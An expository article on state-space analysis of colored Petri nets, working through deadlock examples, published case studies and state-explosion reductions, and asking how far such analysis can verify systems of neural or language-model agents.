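# Can State-Space Analysis of Colored Petri Nets Verify Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Components?

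## Petri nets, state spaces and neural agents

State-space analysis of colored Petri nets checks systems in which several processes run at once and exchange data. An analyst models the system in a graphical language, the colored Petri net. A computer then lists every configuration the model can reach and searches for bad ones, such as those in which every process is waiting for another. Typical applications are communication protocols, production systems and office workflows. Groups of AI agents that pass messages and share files are also concurrent systems, and they can block one another or act in a forbidden order. But each agent contains a trained neural network and can carry far more data from step to step than a communication protocol does.

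### Places, tokens and transitions

Petri nets are named after the German computer scientist Carl Adam Petri, who analyzed them in a 1962 dissertation. A Petri net has two kinds of node. Places (circles in a diagram) hold tokens, and transitions (rectangles) move them. Arrows called arcs run only from places to transitions or from transitions to places. A transition can fire when every place with an arc into it holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places at the end of the outgoing arcs, in one indivisible step. When several transitions can fire, the net does not specify which fires first, so it suits processes that run side by side at unpredictable speeds.

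A Petri net can model two programs, A and B, that need the same two files. Program A takes file 1 and then file 2, program B takes them in the opposite order, and each returns both files when it finishes. The net has one token for each free file and one for each program. The place of a program's token shows whether the program is waiting, holding one file, or finished. The transition "A takes file 1" needs a token in each of the places "A waiting" and "file 1 free". It removes both tokens and puts one in "A holds file 1".

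A marking is a complete record of which tokens lie in which places of a net. In the example's initial marking, both programs are waiting and both files are free.

### Colors, guards and arc expressions

Tokens in an ordinary net are all alike, so programs A and B need separate places, and a hundred programs would need a hundred sets of places. The researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark who developed colored nets name this as one of two serious drawbacks of ordinary nets in practice. Without data, every manipulation of data had to go into the net's structure, and models often became excessively large. (The other drawback was the lack of modules.)

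In a colored net, each token carries a data value, its color, and each place accepts only values of one type, its color set. *Coloured Petri Nets* (Jensen and Kristensen, 2009), the standard textbook, explains the language with a small protocol that sends a text in six numbered packets over an unreliable network. The place PacketsToSend holds six tokens, each a pair of a number and a piece of text, such as (1, "COL"). The place NextSend holds the number of the packet to send next. The transition SendPacket has an arc from NextSend with the expression n and an arc from PacketsToSend with the expression (n, d), where n and d are variables. If NextSend holds 1, then n must be 1, so only the first packet matches (n, d), and d must be "COL". This assignment of values to variables is called a binding. Firing SendPacket with this binding puts a copy of the first packet on the network.

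Arc expressions can also compute their results from the values of variables. The transition for the network has a true-or-false variable, success, and its outgoing arc delivers the packet if success is true and nothing if it is false, so the net can model packet loss without extra places. A guard is a further condition on the data. Kristensen's (2010) course slides, *Coloured Petri Nets*, present a variant of the protocol that uses guards so that one transition accepts a packet only if its number n equals the expected number k, and another discards it only if the two differ.

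Formally, a colored net without modules is a list of nine parts, CPN = (P, T, A, Σ, V, C, G, E, I):

| Symbol | Part | Gloss | In the packet protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Places | A finite set of containers for tokens | Eight places |
| T | Transitions | A finite set of events, with no member in common with P | Five transitions |
| A | Arcs | Directed links from a place to a transition or the reverse | Eighteen arcs |
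| Σ | Color sets | A finite set of non-empty data types | Integers, texts, pairs of the two, true/false |
| V | Variables | A finite set of names, each with a type from Σ | n, k, d, data, success |
| C | Color function | Gives each place its color set | NextSend takes integers |
| G | Guards | Gives each transition a true-or-false condition | Always true |
| E | Arc expressions | Gives each arc a formula for the tokens it removes or adds | (n, d) on the arc out of PacketsToSend |
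| I | Initial marking | Gives each place its starting tokens | Six packets in PacketsToSend, 1 in NextSend |

A marking M assigns to each place p a multiset of values M(p), a collection in which the same value may occur more than once. Transition t can fire in M with binding b if its guard is true under b and every input place p holds the tokens specified by the arc expression (E(p,t)⟨b⟩ ≤ M(p)). Firing t produces the marking M′(p) = M(p) − E(p,t)⟨b⟩ + E(t,p)⟨b⟩ for each place p, where a missing arc counts as no tokens.

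Two features of colored Petri nets matter for neural agents. The set Σ of color sets must be finite, but a color set in it may be infinite, such as the integers. Jensen and Kristensen also leave open the programming language for guards and arc expressions.

### Modules, ports and sockets

A large model consists of modules. In the packet protocol, these are a sender, a network and a receiver, connected by a top-level net. The top-level net represents each module as a single box, called a substitution transition. Some places inside a module are ports, tagged as input, output or both. The places connected to the box in the top-level net are sockets. The modeler assigns each port to a socket, and the two then behave as one place, so a token that arrives in the socket is also in the port. The sender's output port and the network's input port share a socket, so a packet passes directly from the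 sender to the network.

According to the help pages of CPN Tools, the program for which the textbook was written, substitution transitions add convenience but nothing fundamentally new. A composed model is still one net with one set of markings. A model can use the same module several times, for instance as two receivers, each with its own tokens, but Jensen and Kristensen note that the number of copies stays fixed throughout a simulation. If a system starts new agents while it runs, its model must therefore represent them by tokens that carry an agent's name, inside a shared module.

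### Where the nets and their tools come from

Kurt Jensen and colleagues at Aarhus developed colored nets. The University of Magdeburg's catalogue of Petri-net variants lists them under a 1981 publication by Jensen and classes them as a descendant of predicate/transition nets. The Aarhus group built CPN Tools between 2000 and 2010, then handed it to Eindhoven University of Technology. The program edits and simulates colored nets and generates their state spaces, and most published case studies use it.

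Development of CPN Tools has since stopped, according to a notice on its *State-space Analysis* (2018) page, and CPN IDE has replaced it. Verbeek and Fahland explain in *CPN IDE* (2023) that this happened because few people could still change the old editor, which was written in BETA, an uncommon language. CPN IDE combines a new editor with the old simulator, and the newest version listed on its *Latest downloads* page is 1.24.1031. Verbeek and Fahland present it as a tool for editing and simulating, and their announcement does not mention state spaces.

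*CPN-Py* (Berti and van der Aalst, 2025) describes a newer Python library for state-space analysis that builds the graph of reachable markings, finds the dead ones and reads files from CPN Tools. The library uses a language model to translate the guards and arc expressions in those files, so an imported net needs careful checking before anyone trusts its state space. Renew, a tool for related high-level nets, is also under active development. The University of Hamburg's *Download Renew 5.0* (2026) page dates the current version to May 18, 2026, and labels its analysis package experimental.

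### State spaces and what they can show

The state space of a net is a graph with a node for every reachable marking and an arc for every firing between them. A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings can produce it from the initial marking. The example with two programs and two files has nine reachable markings, because each program can be waiting, holding a file or finished, and every combination can occur. Ten arcs connect them.

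Two of the nine markings are dead, meaning that no transition can fire. One is a deadlock, in which A holds file 1, B holds file 2, and each waits forever for the other. In the other, both programs have finished, as intended. A computer can find both markings by looking for nodes without outgoing arcs, but it can't determine from the graph alone which one is the failure, so the analyst has to specify the intended end state.

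The packet protocol is a more realistically sized example of the same analysis. Its original state space is infinite because the sender may repeat a packet any number of times and every copy adds a token. In *State Spaces and Behavioural Properties*, Jensen and Kristensen therefore add a place called Limit, which allows at most three packets and acknowledgments on the network at once. With this limit, the state space has 13,215 markings and 52,784 arcs, and CPN Tools computed it in 53 seconds. In the only dead marking, all six packets have arrived in the right order.

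Requirements on a system fall into two classes. The first, safety properties, require that something bad never happens, and a single finite run is enough to refute one. Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, and so is the rule that the protocol's sender should always be at the packet the receiver expects or the one before it. Jensen and Kristensen found 7,020 markings that break this rule, the nearest 18 firings from the start. A newer acknowledgment can overtake an older one on the network, and the older one then sets the sender back when it arrives. The protocol still delivers the right text whenever it stops, but its designer might have assumed that the rule held.

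A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Only an infinite run can violate it, because after any finite number of steps the good thing might still happen. "All six packets eventually arrive" is a liveness property, and the protocol violates it because the network may lose every packet the sender sends. But Jensen and Kristensen found that every infinite run of the model contains infinitely many losses, so the transmission finishes if the network eventually stops losing packets.

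In Petri-net theory, a transition is live if, from every reachable marking, some continuation lets it fire again. Despite the similar name, this is weaker than a liveness property, which concerns what must happen and not just what can.

### What a neural component adds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, and the usual assumption in verification is that they stay fixed afterwards. (If a network went on learning while it ran, its weights would belong to its state.) A neural component with fixed weights takes an input x at each step, produces an output y, and carries a state h over to the next step:

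(yₜ, hₜ₊₁) = f(xₜ, hₜ)

In a recurrent network, which processes sequences, h is the hidden vector, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. In a language-model agent, h is mostly text: the instructions, the messages so far, the model's own replies and the results of the tools it has used. It also includes any files or database that the agent can write to and read back. The language model keeps no state between calls, so the program around it sends the accumulated text back each time.

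A component without h follows a memoryless policy, a rule that picks the action from the current state alone. For such an agent, the marking only needs to describe the agent's surroundings, because the agent will do the same thing whenever they recur. An agent with memory may act differently the second time, so the marking must also include h, and two markings that differ only in one sentence of an agent's context count as distinct.

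A network with fixed outputs gives the same y for the same x and h. Language models usually sample their outputs instead. They compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, called a token, and draw one at random according to those probabilities. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of a Petri net. An exhaustive check has to follow every output with a nonzero probability.

The definition of a colored net allows all this. A token can carry h as its color, and an arc expression can compute f. In CPN-Py, as Berti and van der Aalst describe it, a guard can call an external library, which could run a neural network. A sampled reply would be a free variable, like success in the packet protocol. However, CPN Tools tries all values of a free variable only if its color set is small, by default fewer than 100 values, so it can handle an agent that chooses from a short menu of actions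 but not one that writes free text.

### Two questions in one

Whether state-space analysis can verify a system of such agents depends first on whether the model's state space is finite and small enough to list. A hidden vector of 256 numbers at 32 bits each has 2⁸¹⁹² possible values, more than 10²⁴⁶⁶. The system may reach only a tiny fraction of them, but finding out which ones requires exploring the state space. If every step adds text to an agent's context, no marking ever recurs, and the list of states grows until the run ends or the context is full. External memory without a size limit removes even that bound, and for some unbounded models verification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

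The second question is whether the model accurately represents the real system. *Composability Verification of Complex Systems Using Colored Petri Nets* (Mahmood, Askari and Sarjoughian, 2021) makes the standard distinction between verification, which is building the model right, and validation, which is building the right model. A complete state space settles only questions of verification. Recent work on language models and formal checking acknowledges this gap. In *CIR+CVN* (2026), a language model writes a structured description of a concurrent program, and the method exhaustively checks a Petri net for that description, but there is no general proof that the description is equivalent to the source code. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts a graph of steps from agent software and checks, for example, whether a human must approve an action before a destructive tool can run. This takes less than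 a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it does not check what the language model writes at each step.

Limiting a model to make its state space finite can also change its behavior. The Limit place makes the packet protocol finite by stopping the sender after three packets until the network acts. The model therefore no longer includes the endless run in which the sender keeps sending and the network never handles a packet. A real sender with no such limit could still produce that run.

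## How exploration checks a composed model, and what case studies found

To build a state space, a computer tries every possible firing in every marking it finds. It keeps a store of all the markings found so far and a queue of those it still has to explore. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the initial marking in the store and in the queue.
2. Take the first marking, M, out of the queue.
3. List every transition that can fire in M, with every binding for which it can fire.
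4. Fire each of them from M and look up the result, M′, in the store. If M′ is new, add it to the store and to the end of the queue. Whether or not it is new, draw an arc from M to M′ and label it with the transition and the binding.
5. Stop if the queue is empty. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Jensen and Kristensen work through the first rounds for the packet protocol with its Limit place. In marking 1, the only possible firing is the sender putting packet 1 on the network, which gives marking 2. From marking 2, the network can deliver the packet (marking 3), the sender can send a second copy (marking 4), or the network can lose the packet. The loss leads back to marking 1, so it adds an arc to the graph but no new marking.

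The procedure can't miss a reachable marking. Every marking that enters the store also enters the queue, and the computer tries every firing from it when its turn comes. So if the store contains every marking that is n firings from the start, it will eventually contain every marking that is n + 1 firings away. Each marking enters the queue only once, so the procedure stops if the state space is finite. If the state space is infinite, the procedure runs until the memory is full or someone stops it.

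Exploring a composed model needs no extra step, because its modules form a single net. The graph contains every possible order of steps across modules, including orders that tests would rarely produce.

### Searching the finished graph

Once the queue is empty, checking a requirement means searching the graph. According to CPN Tools' *Make state space queries* (2018), the program has standard queries for common properties, such as whether one marking is reachable from another. Users can write others in CPN ML, the program's language.

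Dead markings are the easiest to find because they are the nodes without outgoing arcs. To find a goal marking, the analyst writes a condition that is true of the intended result, and the computer tests it on every node. For the packet protocol, Jensen and Kristensen's condition is that the full text has arrived, the sender and receiver are both waiting for a seventh packet, and the network is empty. Only marking 4,868 satisfies this condition, and it is also the only dead marking.

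A search for forbidden markings works in the same way, except that the analyst hopes to find none. Aarhus University's *Advanced State Space Methods and ASAP* uses the example of a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. Two neighbors can't share a chopstick, so a marking in which both are eating is forbidden.

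If a search finds a bad marking, the path to it is a counterexample. To recover this path, the computer only has to record the arc by which it first reached each marking, then follow these arcs back to the start. The path is as short as possible because the first-in, first-out queue makes the computer explore markings in order of their distance from the start. In the packet protocol, the counterexample that shows the sender falling behind the receiver lists all 18 firings with their data, and a designer can replay it in the simulator.

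Jensen and Kristensen point out that a partial state space can reveal errors but can't, in general, verify a property. A dead marking in a partial state space is real if the computer has already checked that marking for enabled transitions and found none. If the computer has found no dead markings so far, one may still exist in the unexplored part.

A query that finds a goal marking shows only that some run reaches the goal. Other runs may end up in markings from which the goal can't be reached. A stronger requirement is that the goal stays reachable from every reachable marking. Jensen and Kristensen call a marking with this property a home marking. To test for it, the computer sorts the graph into groups of markings that can all reach one another (strongly connected components) and looks for terminal groups, which no firing leaves. A dead marking is a terminal group of one. A home marking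 exists only if the graph has exactly one terminal group.

A revised packet protocol shows why checking for deadlocks is not enough. The receiver originally acknowledged every packet, but in the revision it acknowledges only the packet it expects, which cuts the state space from 13,215 markings to 1,823. There is still a single dead marking, in which all six packets have arrived, so the revised protocol would pass a deadlock check. But the state space has no home marking, and a query finds six terminal groups of markings in which the protocol runs forever without finishing. The nearest is four firings from the start: the sender sends packet 1, the network delivers it, the receiver accepts it, and the network loses the acknowledgment. The sender then keeps resending packet 1, which the receiver ignores.

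### Two agents and two locks

A variant of the example with two programs and two files is small enough to explore by hand. Agents A and B share two locks, r1 and r2. A lock is a permission, for instance to edit a certain file, that only one agent can hold at a time. Each agent takes one lock, then the other, then releases both and repeats the cycle. A takes r1 first, and B takes r2 first.

A colored net can model this with four places and three transitions. The place Free holds the locks that no agent has taken. The places Idle, HasOne and HasBoth hold tokens with the color A or B. TakeFirst moves an agent x from Idle to HasOne and removes the lock first(x) from Free, where first(A) = r1 and first(B) = r2. TakeSecond moves x from HasOne to HasBoth and removes the other lock. Release moves x back to Idle and returns both locks to Free.

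| Marking | A holds | B holds | Free | Possible firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (initial) | – | – | r1, r2 | A takes r1 → M2; B takes r2 → M3 |
| M2 | r1 | – | r2 | A takes r2 → M4; B takes r2 → M5 |
| M3 | – | r2 | r1 | A takes r1 → M5; B takes r1 → M6 |
| M4 | r1, r2 | – | – | A releases both → M1 |
| M5 | r1 | r2 | – | none |
| M6 | – | r1, r2 | – | B releases both → M1 |

The exploration begins with M1 in the queue. The two firings from M1 produce M2 and M3. Exploring M2 adds M4 and M5. When the computer explores M3, it reaches M5 again, finds it in the store and adds only an arc. B's other step from M3 produces M6. M4 and M6 lead back to M1, and M5 has no successors. After six rounds the queue is empty, and the graph has six markings and eight arcs.

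M5 is the only dead marking, and it is a deadlock because the agents are meant to keep working. The counterexample is two firings long (A takes r1, then B takes r2). Other queries would not have revealed the deadlock. A search for a goal marking in which A holds both locks succeeds, because M4 is reachable. A search for forbidden markings in which both agents hold the same lock correctly finds nothing.

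Alone with the two locks, agent A can be idle, hold r1, or hold both, and three arcs connect these markings in a cycle. B's graph has the same shape. Neither agent can deadlock alone, so each passes its own check, but the two can deadlock when they run together.

The usual repair is to make both agents take r1 first, which in the net means changing one value, first(B). The composed model then has five markings and six arcs. Either agent may take r1, and the other must wait until r1 is released. Whoever holds r1 can always take r2 as well, so no marking is dead. B may still never work, because in one infinite run A repeatedly takes and releases the locks while B stays idle. To exclude that run, the model needs a rule about turns, or the analyst must assume fair scheduling.

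The repair also depends on the agents keeping to the order. If a neural network unpredictably chose which lock to take first, the model would have to allow both orders for both agents. That version has nine markings, 14 arcs and two deadlocks. A designer could restore the guarantee by enforcing the order outside the network, for instance with a program that never gives r2 to an agent that doesn't already hold r1.

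| Model | Markings | Arcs | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A starts with r1, B with r2 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Both start with r1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Each may start with either lock | 9 | 14 | 2 |

### Why local checks do not add up

The checks on the single agents were correct under the assumption that a lock is free unless the agent itself holds it. This assumption fails once there is a second agent. In general, a check on one component depends on assumptions about its surroundings, which other components may break.

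The same thing happens when two components exchange requests instead of sharing locks. Craig and Zuberek (2006), in *Compatibility of Software Components*, model a database and a client program that uses it. Their nets have no colors and cover only the interfaces, meaning the order in which a component requests or provides services. Each net must be deadlock-free on its own. In one pairing, the client writes to the database only after a read, and the database accepts reads and writes in any order. The composed net has 15 markings and no deadlock.

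Craig and Zuberek then swap the two nets. The client now reads and writes in any order, while the database requires exactly one write after each read. This composed net has 17 markings, three of which are deadlocks. Judging by the firing sequences leading to them, the client gets stuck if it tries to write before it has read anything, to read twice in a row, or to close the database straight after a read.

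In general, a client and a database are compatible if the database can serve every sequence of requests the client can make, which is true exactly when the composed net has no deadlock. To check this, an analyst needs a complete description of the client's possible requests. A conventional program's code determines them, but for a client that runs on a language model, the only safe description may be that any request can come at any time. A database that requires a fixed order is incompatible with such a client.

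Craig and Zuberek also describe how to use siphons to look for deadlocks without listing all markings. A siphon is a set of places such that every transition that puts a token into the set also takes one out of it. An empty siphon therefore stays empty, and an ordinary net can be in a deadlock only if one of its siphons is empty. An analyst can apply this to the lock example after splitting each colored place into one place per color. The places for free r1, free r2, "A has both" and "B has both" then form a siphon, which contains two tokens at the start and none in M5. If both agents take r1 first, the siphon always keeps at least one token. Craig and Zuberek recommend such structural methods for large nets but concede that the known ones are "not really efficient".

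### Errors in a router protocol

A case study on a realistic system can show that exploration finds errors in a model and is feasible at a certain size, but not that the model matches the finished system or that a larger configuration would behave the same way. Jensen and Kristensen write that a few small configurations are often enough in practice, although nobody can be totally sure that larger ones have the same properties.

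Jensen and Kristensen's *Industrial Applications* describes a project with the company Ericsson Telebit that provides some of the best evidence for error-finding. The company was designing a protocol for networks of mobile devices. A gateway connects such a network to a router, and the router assigns the network a prefix, the shared first part of its devices' internet addresses. The router and gateway must record the same assignment.

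Much of the benefit came before any exploration. Building the colored net took 70 hours of work, and two reviews of it found 24 issues, nine of them protocol errors. A third review found nothing more. The team then generated state spaces. The original model allowed any number of packets in its four buffers, so they limited it to one packet per buffer and two in total.

The team began with the simplest case, with one prefix, no packet loss and no prefix expiry. The state space had 46 markings and 65 arcs. In its single dead marking, the router had assigned the prefix but the gateway didn't have it. In the counterexample, the router advertises itself twice. After the first advertisement, the gateway requests a prefix and gets it. After the second, it asks again, but the router has no prefixes left and replies with an empty list, so the gateway discards the prefix it had. The team changed the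 protocol so that the router always replies with all the prefixes it has assigned to that gateway. The new state space had 34 markings and no dead ones, and the router and gateway agreed in every marking of its only terminal group.

Then they allowed packets to get lost, and a new dead marking appeared. If the packet with the router's last prefix is lost, the router has nothing left to advertise and never sends it again. A second change removed this deadlock. The resulting state space (68 markings, 160 arcs) had no dead markings, but it had two terminal groups of 20 markings each, and in one of them the router and gateway stayed inconsistent forever. A third change removed this permanent inconsistency.

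Exploration found three design errors that experts had missed in three rounds of review, and the graphs that exposed them had at most 68 markings each. But the check of the router protocol allowed at most one packet in each buffer, so it left out cases where packets overtake each other. Overtaking had let the sender fall behind in the earlier packet protocol.

### The elevator study

Mahmood and colleagues ask more directly about composition: whether modelers can assemble a system from reusable components and then verify the whole. They divide the requirements into two sets, RS = ⟨O, S⟩. The objectives O are final states that the components should reach together. The constraints S are properties that must hold throughout, such as freedom from deadlock.

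Their example is an elevator that serves six floors, with three or four passengers waiting on each. The objective is that all passengers reach their destinations, and the constraint is that the door never opens while the elevator is moving. The model consists of four components:

- The panel is the set of call buttons on the floors. It puts arriving passengers in a queue and turns their calls into a list of trips.
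- The door lets in passengers from the current floor until nobody is left or the cabin is full.
- The cabin holds up to ten passengers and collects their destinations.
- The motor moves the elevator up or down, brakes at the right floor and updates the current floor.

Each passenger is a token with an identifier, a current floor and a desired floor. After generating the state space, Mahmood and colleagues search for a marking in which every passenger has arrived. They find it at node 223 and display the shortest path to it from node 1. That node number is low for about 20 passengers, probably because the queues fix most of the order of events and leave few alternatives to explore.

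The path to node 223 shows only that all passengers *can* reach their floor, while the objective is that they *must*. The lock example also has a goal marking, yet agents on their way to it can end in the deadlock. To show that all passengers must arrive, the analyst would have to check that node 223 is reachable from every other node and that no run can avoid it forever. The elevator may well pass both checks, but the path alone doesn't show that it does.

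The check of the constraint is stronger because it covers the whole graph. Mahmood and colleagues treat the door as open when the place Entered holds tokens, and the elevator as moving when RotatingLeft or RotatingRight holds one. They find no marking in which both conditions hold. This is a proper safety check on the model as long as Entered holds a token whenever the door is open. If the door could also open without anyone entering, the query would miss it.

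Mahmood and colleagues then reuse their components in a building with two elevators, where passengers pick one at random. The goal is again reachable and the constraint again holds, which they take as support for reusing verified components. However, they reached this result by applying the whole verification process to the new model. Reuse saved them modeling work, but the earlier result did not carry over to the new composition. The lock example shows why it could not carry over automatically.

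The weakest part of the study is its proposal for large state spaces, which is to treat components as black boxes and keep only those markings in the graph where at least one place of the top-level net contains a token. This requires the finished graph, but time and memory run out while the computer is still building it. The method can therefore make a state space easier to read, but it doesn't help when the graph is too large to build.

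The other objection is that the deletion can remove the errors. Suppose the lock example is a composed model in which the place Free belongs to the top-level net and the agents' places are inside their modules. M4, M5 and M6 have no free lock, so the method deletes them, including M5, the only deadlock. This leaves M1 with arcs to M2 and M3, which now look dead although both have outgoing arcs in the full graph. An analyst would see two false deadlocks and miss the real one. Other reductions are proven to preserve deadlocks, and they avoid building the full graph.

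### Deadlines, trains and air traffic

*Colored Petri Net-based Modeling and Formal Analysis of Component-based Applications*, by Kumar, Dubey and Karsai, describes work on a larger scale. Their group at Vanderbilt University builds software for systems such as clusters of satellites, in which many small components share a few processors. They want to rule out missed deadlines. They generate a colored net from an application's design, including a clock and the worst-case duration of each computing step. They then search for markings in which the clock has reached an operation's deadline before the operation is complete.

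One example is an application that plans a satellite's trajectory. A sensor component signals that new data is available, and a planning component fetches the data and updates the course. The planning operation finishes 56 milliseconds after it enters the queue. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the search would report a violation when the clock reaches 51.

The state space of such a model is infinite, so Kumar and colleagues explore only a limited number of hyperperiods, the intervals after which the processors' schedule repeats. Over ten hyperperiods, the trajectory application has 180 states, which took about one second to generate. Their largest test, with 100 threads on five computers, has 485,552 states and took 36.5 minutes. This is good evidence that exploration is feasible for a composed system of moderate size. It is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a delay that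 builds up slowly could cause a missed deadline in the eleventh hyperperiod, and every result depends on the designers' estimates of how long each step takes.

Adobbati and Mikulski (2025), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets*, come closest to addressing multi-agent systems, although their nets have no colors. They translate each agent's finite list of states and actions into a Petri net, then join the nets by merging the actions that agents perform together. They prove that the state space of the composed net has exactly the same structure as the reachable part of the agents' joint behavior. The paper does not cover verification, but this theorem justifies exploring the composed net in place of the original agents.

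The running example has two trains, one tunnel and a controller. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel or past it, and the controller shows green or has reserved the tunnel for one of the trains. That gives 27 combinations, of which only eight are reachable if a train and the controller change state together. None of the eight has both trains in the tunnel.

Adobbati and Mikulski also compose the same agents so that the train and the controller change state separately, each reading the other's current state before it acts. The trains still never meet in the tunnel. But once the controller has let train 1 in, a fast enough train 1 can enter repeatedly before the controller withdraws its permission, and train 2 may wait forever. The controller alone can prevent this in the original composition, but in this one the trains have to cooperate. A result about a composed model therefore depends on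 how the components communicate as well as on what each of them does. For agents with neural networks, the more basic difficulty is getting the complete, finite list of each agent's states that the analysis starts from.

A recent model of air traffic control appears to include a neural network. *Framework for Formal Modelling of Metaverse Applications Using Hierarchical Colored Petri Nets* (Amin, Noor and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual control tower in which a controller works through an avatar. Six modules represent the controller, the network, the central engine, the virtual and physical environments, and a cloud server. The main text reports a state space of 210 markings and 553 arcs, but a results table lists between 1,305 and 2,235 markings for each of four commands, and it is unclear how these figures fit together.

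The queries vary in quality. One requirement is that the virtual environment can't be starting up and refreshing its view at the same time. Amin and colleagues test that no reachable marking combines the two, which is the right form for a safety property. Another requirement is that the cloud server makes predictions only if the engine has sent it the necessary parameters. The query for this requirement tests whether some path leads from loading the parameters to a prediction, but such a path would also exist in a faulty model where the server sometimes predicts without parameters. A proper test would remove all markings in which the engine is loading parameters and then check whether a prediction is still reachable from the initial marking.

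One of the four commands is to get recommendations from a deep neural network, for example when two aircraft try to land at the same time. The model represents the network's work as ordinary transitions with names such as "Cloud Offloading" and "Process Results". The tokens that pass through them carry a sender's name, the placeholder text "DATA" and the command number, but no aircraft positions or recommendation. The state space can therefore show that a request for advice gets an answer, but not whether the advice would keep two aircraft apart. Replacing the neural network with a different one, or with a random choice, would leave the state space unchanged. Although the model omits this data, Amin and colleagues still report that state explosion was a drawback of the method, and they expect that the state spaces of highly complex applications may be too large to construct in full.

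## How state spaces grow, and what reductions preserve

State explosion, the drawback that Amin and colleagues reported, means that a state space grows rapidly as a model gains components or data. The lock example is small enough that we can count how many states an added component or more data produces.

### Counting the markings

Suppose each agent in the lock example also writes a draft. It picks one of d possible drafts when it takes its first lock and keeps it until it releases both locks. The initial marking contains no draft, so it still exists only once. In four other markings (M2, M3, M4 and M6) exactly one agent holds locks, so each of them now comes in d versions. In M5 both agents hold a lock and a draft, which gives d × d versions. The total number of markings is

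1 + 4d + d²

With only one possible draft, the model has the original six markings. With 1,000 possible drafts, it has 1,004,001, and a million of those are copies of the same deadlock. If each draft is a 16-bit number (d = 65,536), the model has about 4.3 billion markings.

To add agents, place n of them in a ring with one lock between each pair of neighbors, and let each agent take the lock on its left and then the one on its right. This is the philosophers' puzzle, and for n = 2 it is the lock example. When every agent holds its first lock, all of them are stuck, and that deadlock alone has dⁿ versions. In the full count, an agent may be idle, hold one lock with any of d drafts, or hold both locks with any of d drafts. The only restriction is that an agent with both locks must have an idle neighbor on its right, because it has taken that neighbor's first lock. The number of markings N(n)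 then follows the rule

N(n) = (1 + d) · N(n−1) + d · N(n−2)

from n = 4 on, with N(2) = 1 + 4d + d² and N(3) = 1 + 6d + 6d² + d³.

| Agents | Markings with 1 draft | Markings with 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1,004,001 |
| 3 | 14 | 1,006,006,001 |
| 4 | 34 | about 10¹² |
| 10 | 6,726 | about 10³⁰ |

Ten agents without data are easy to check, but a program that lists markings one by one cannot check ten agents with 1,000 drafts each.

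Christensen and Petrucci, in *Modular State Space Analysis of Coloured Petri Nets*, state that n independent processes with m states each have mⁿ combined states, although n × m states would be enough to decide every property. They also state that the state space is smaller when the processes depend more closely on one another. In the ring, the locks have this effect, reducing the number of markings for ten agents with one draft from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 6,726.

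### When the data can go

No guard in this model reads a draft, so whether a transition can fire depends only on the locks. An analyst can therefore delete the drafts and lose only the ability to check statements about them. Every firing in the original model matches one in the reduced model, and every firing in the reduced model matches at least one from each corresponding marking in the original. Deadlocks, forbidden combinations of locks and endless runs are therefore the same in both. This property is known as data independence, and here it reduces 1,004,001 markings to six.

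Deleting the data fails as soon as a guard reads it. In the repaired version of the example, both agents take r1 first and no deadlock is possible. Suppose TakeSecond now has a guard that lets an agent continue only if its draft passes some test. An agent whose draft fails keeps r1 forever, and the other agent waits forever for r1. If the analyst deletes the drafts and the guard, the model again has five markings and no deadlock, so the analysis misses the deadlock that the guard causes.

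The analyst can still reduce each draft to one bit, pass or fail. The model then has seven markings, two of them deadlocks, however many drafts there are. But this reduction requires knowing that the test affects the model only through its result, and that both results can occur. For a test such as "the draft is not empty", both facts are obvious from the guard.

An analysis can delete even data that guards read and still answer some questions. Brandt, Højriis and colleagues, in *Explicit Model Checking Engine for Reachability Analysis of Colored Petri Nets*, remove all colors from a net and keep only the number of tokens in each place. The simplified net allows every run the original allows and possibly more, so if it can never have two tokens in a certain place, neither can the original. If it can have two tokens there, the original still might not, because the run that puts them there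 may depend on a firing that a guard forbids. The original may also deadlock even if the simplified net doesn't, as the lock example shows. When the simplified net leaves a question open, Brandt and colleagues' program explores the colored net.

### Interchangeable agents and values

Symmetry reduction stores one marking for each group of markings that differ only in names. In the dining philosophers example in Jørgensen's *Analysing Coloured Petri Nets by the Occurrence Graph Method*, a marking in which philosophers 1 and 3 are eating is equivalent to one in which 3 and 5 are eating, because moving everyone two seats along turns the first into the second. For each basic color set, the analyst chooses whether the values may change places freely, only rotate, or not change places at all. The exploration then works as before, except that the computer checks whether a new marking is equivalent,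 rather than identical, to a stored one.

In the original lock example, swapping A with B and r1 with r2 turns M2 into M3 and M4 into M6, so four markings are enough. If drafts can be swapped too, the model with 1,000 drafts needs only five: the initial marking, one agent with one lock, one agent with both locks, and two versions of M5, one with equal drafts and one with different drafts. A symbolic marking describes a group of markings that these swaps turn into one another, for example "each agent holds one lock, and their drafts differ". It uses variables where an ordinary marking has values.

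Jørgensen writes that if the chosen symmetries hold in the model, the reduced graph contains the same information as the full one and is typically orders of magnitude smaller. The difficulty is the equivalence test, which in general is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. That problem has no known fast algorithm for all cases. With ten interchangeable agents, a program that tries every renaming has to consider 3,628,800.

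Two language-model agents may be interchangeable if they have the same model and instructions. A planner and a reviewer are not interchangeable, and neither are two agents whose names appear in their prompts, because the names could affect what they write. Drafts are interchangeable only if the Petri net does nothing with them except copy them and test whether they are equal.

### Steps whose order does not matter

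Suppose agents A and B each take ten private steps before they ask for a lock. The full state space contains every combination of their progress, which is 11 × 11 = 121 markings. But the order of private steps doesn't affect the result, so a computer could run all of A's steps before B's and visit only 21 markings. With five such agents, the full state space has 161,051 markings, and the computer could visit only 51.

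Partial-order reduction automates this. In Antti Valmari's version, the computer selects a stubborn set of transitions in each marking. No transition outside the set can enable, disable or otherwise interfere with those inside it until a transition in the set has fired. The computer explores only the firings in the set and postpones the rest.

The basic method preserves every dead marking and shows whether an infinite run exists. It may skip other markings, including forbidden ones. To check other safety properties, the method must also keep any order of steps that matters to the property, and it must not postpone a transition forever, which could happen if one agent ran in a loop. Liveness properties need further conditions of this kind.

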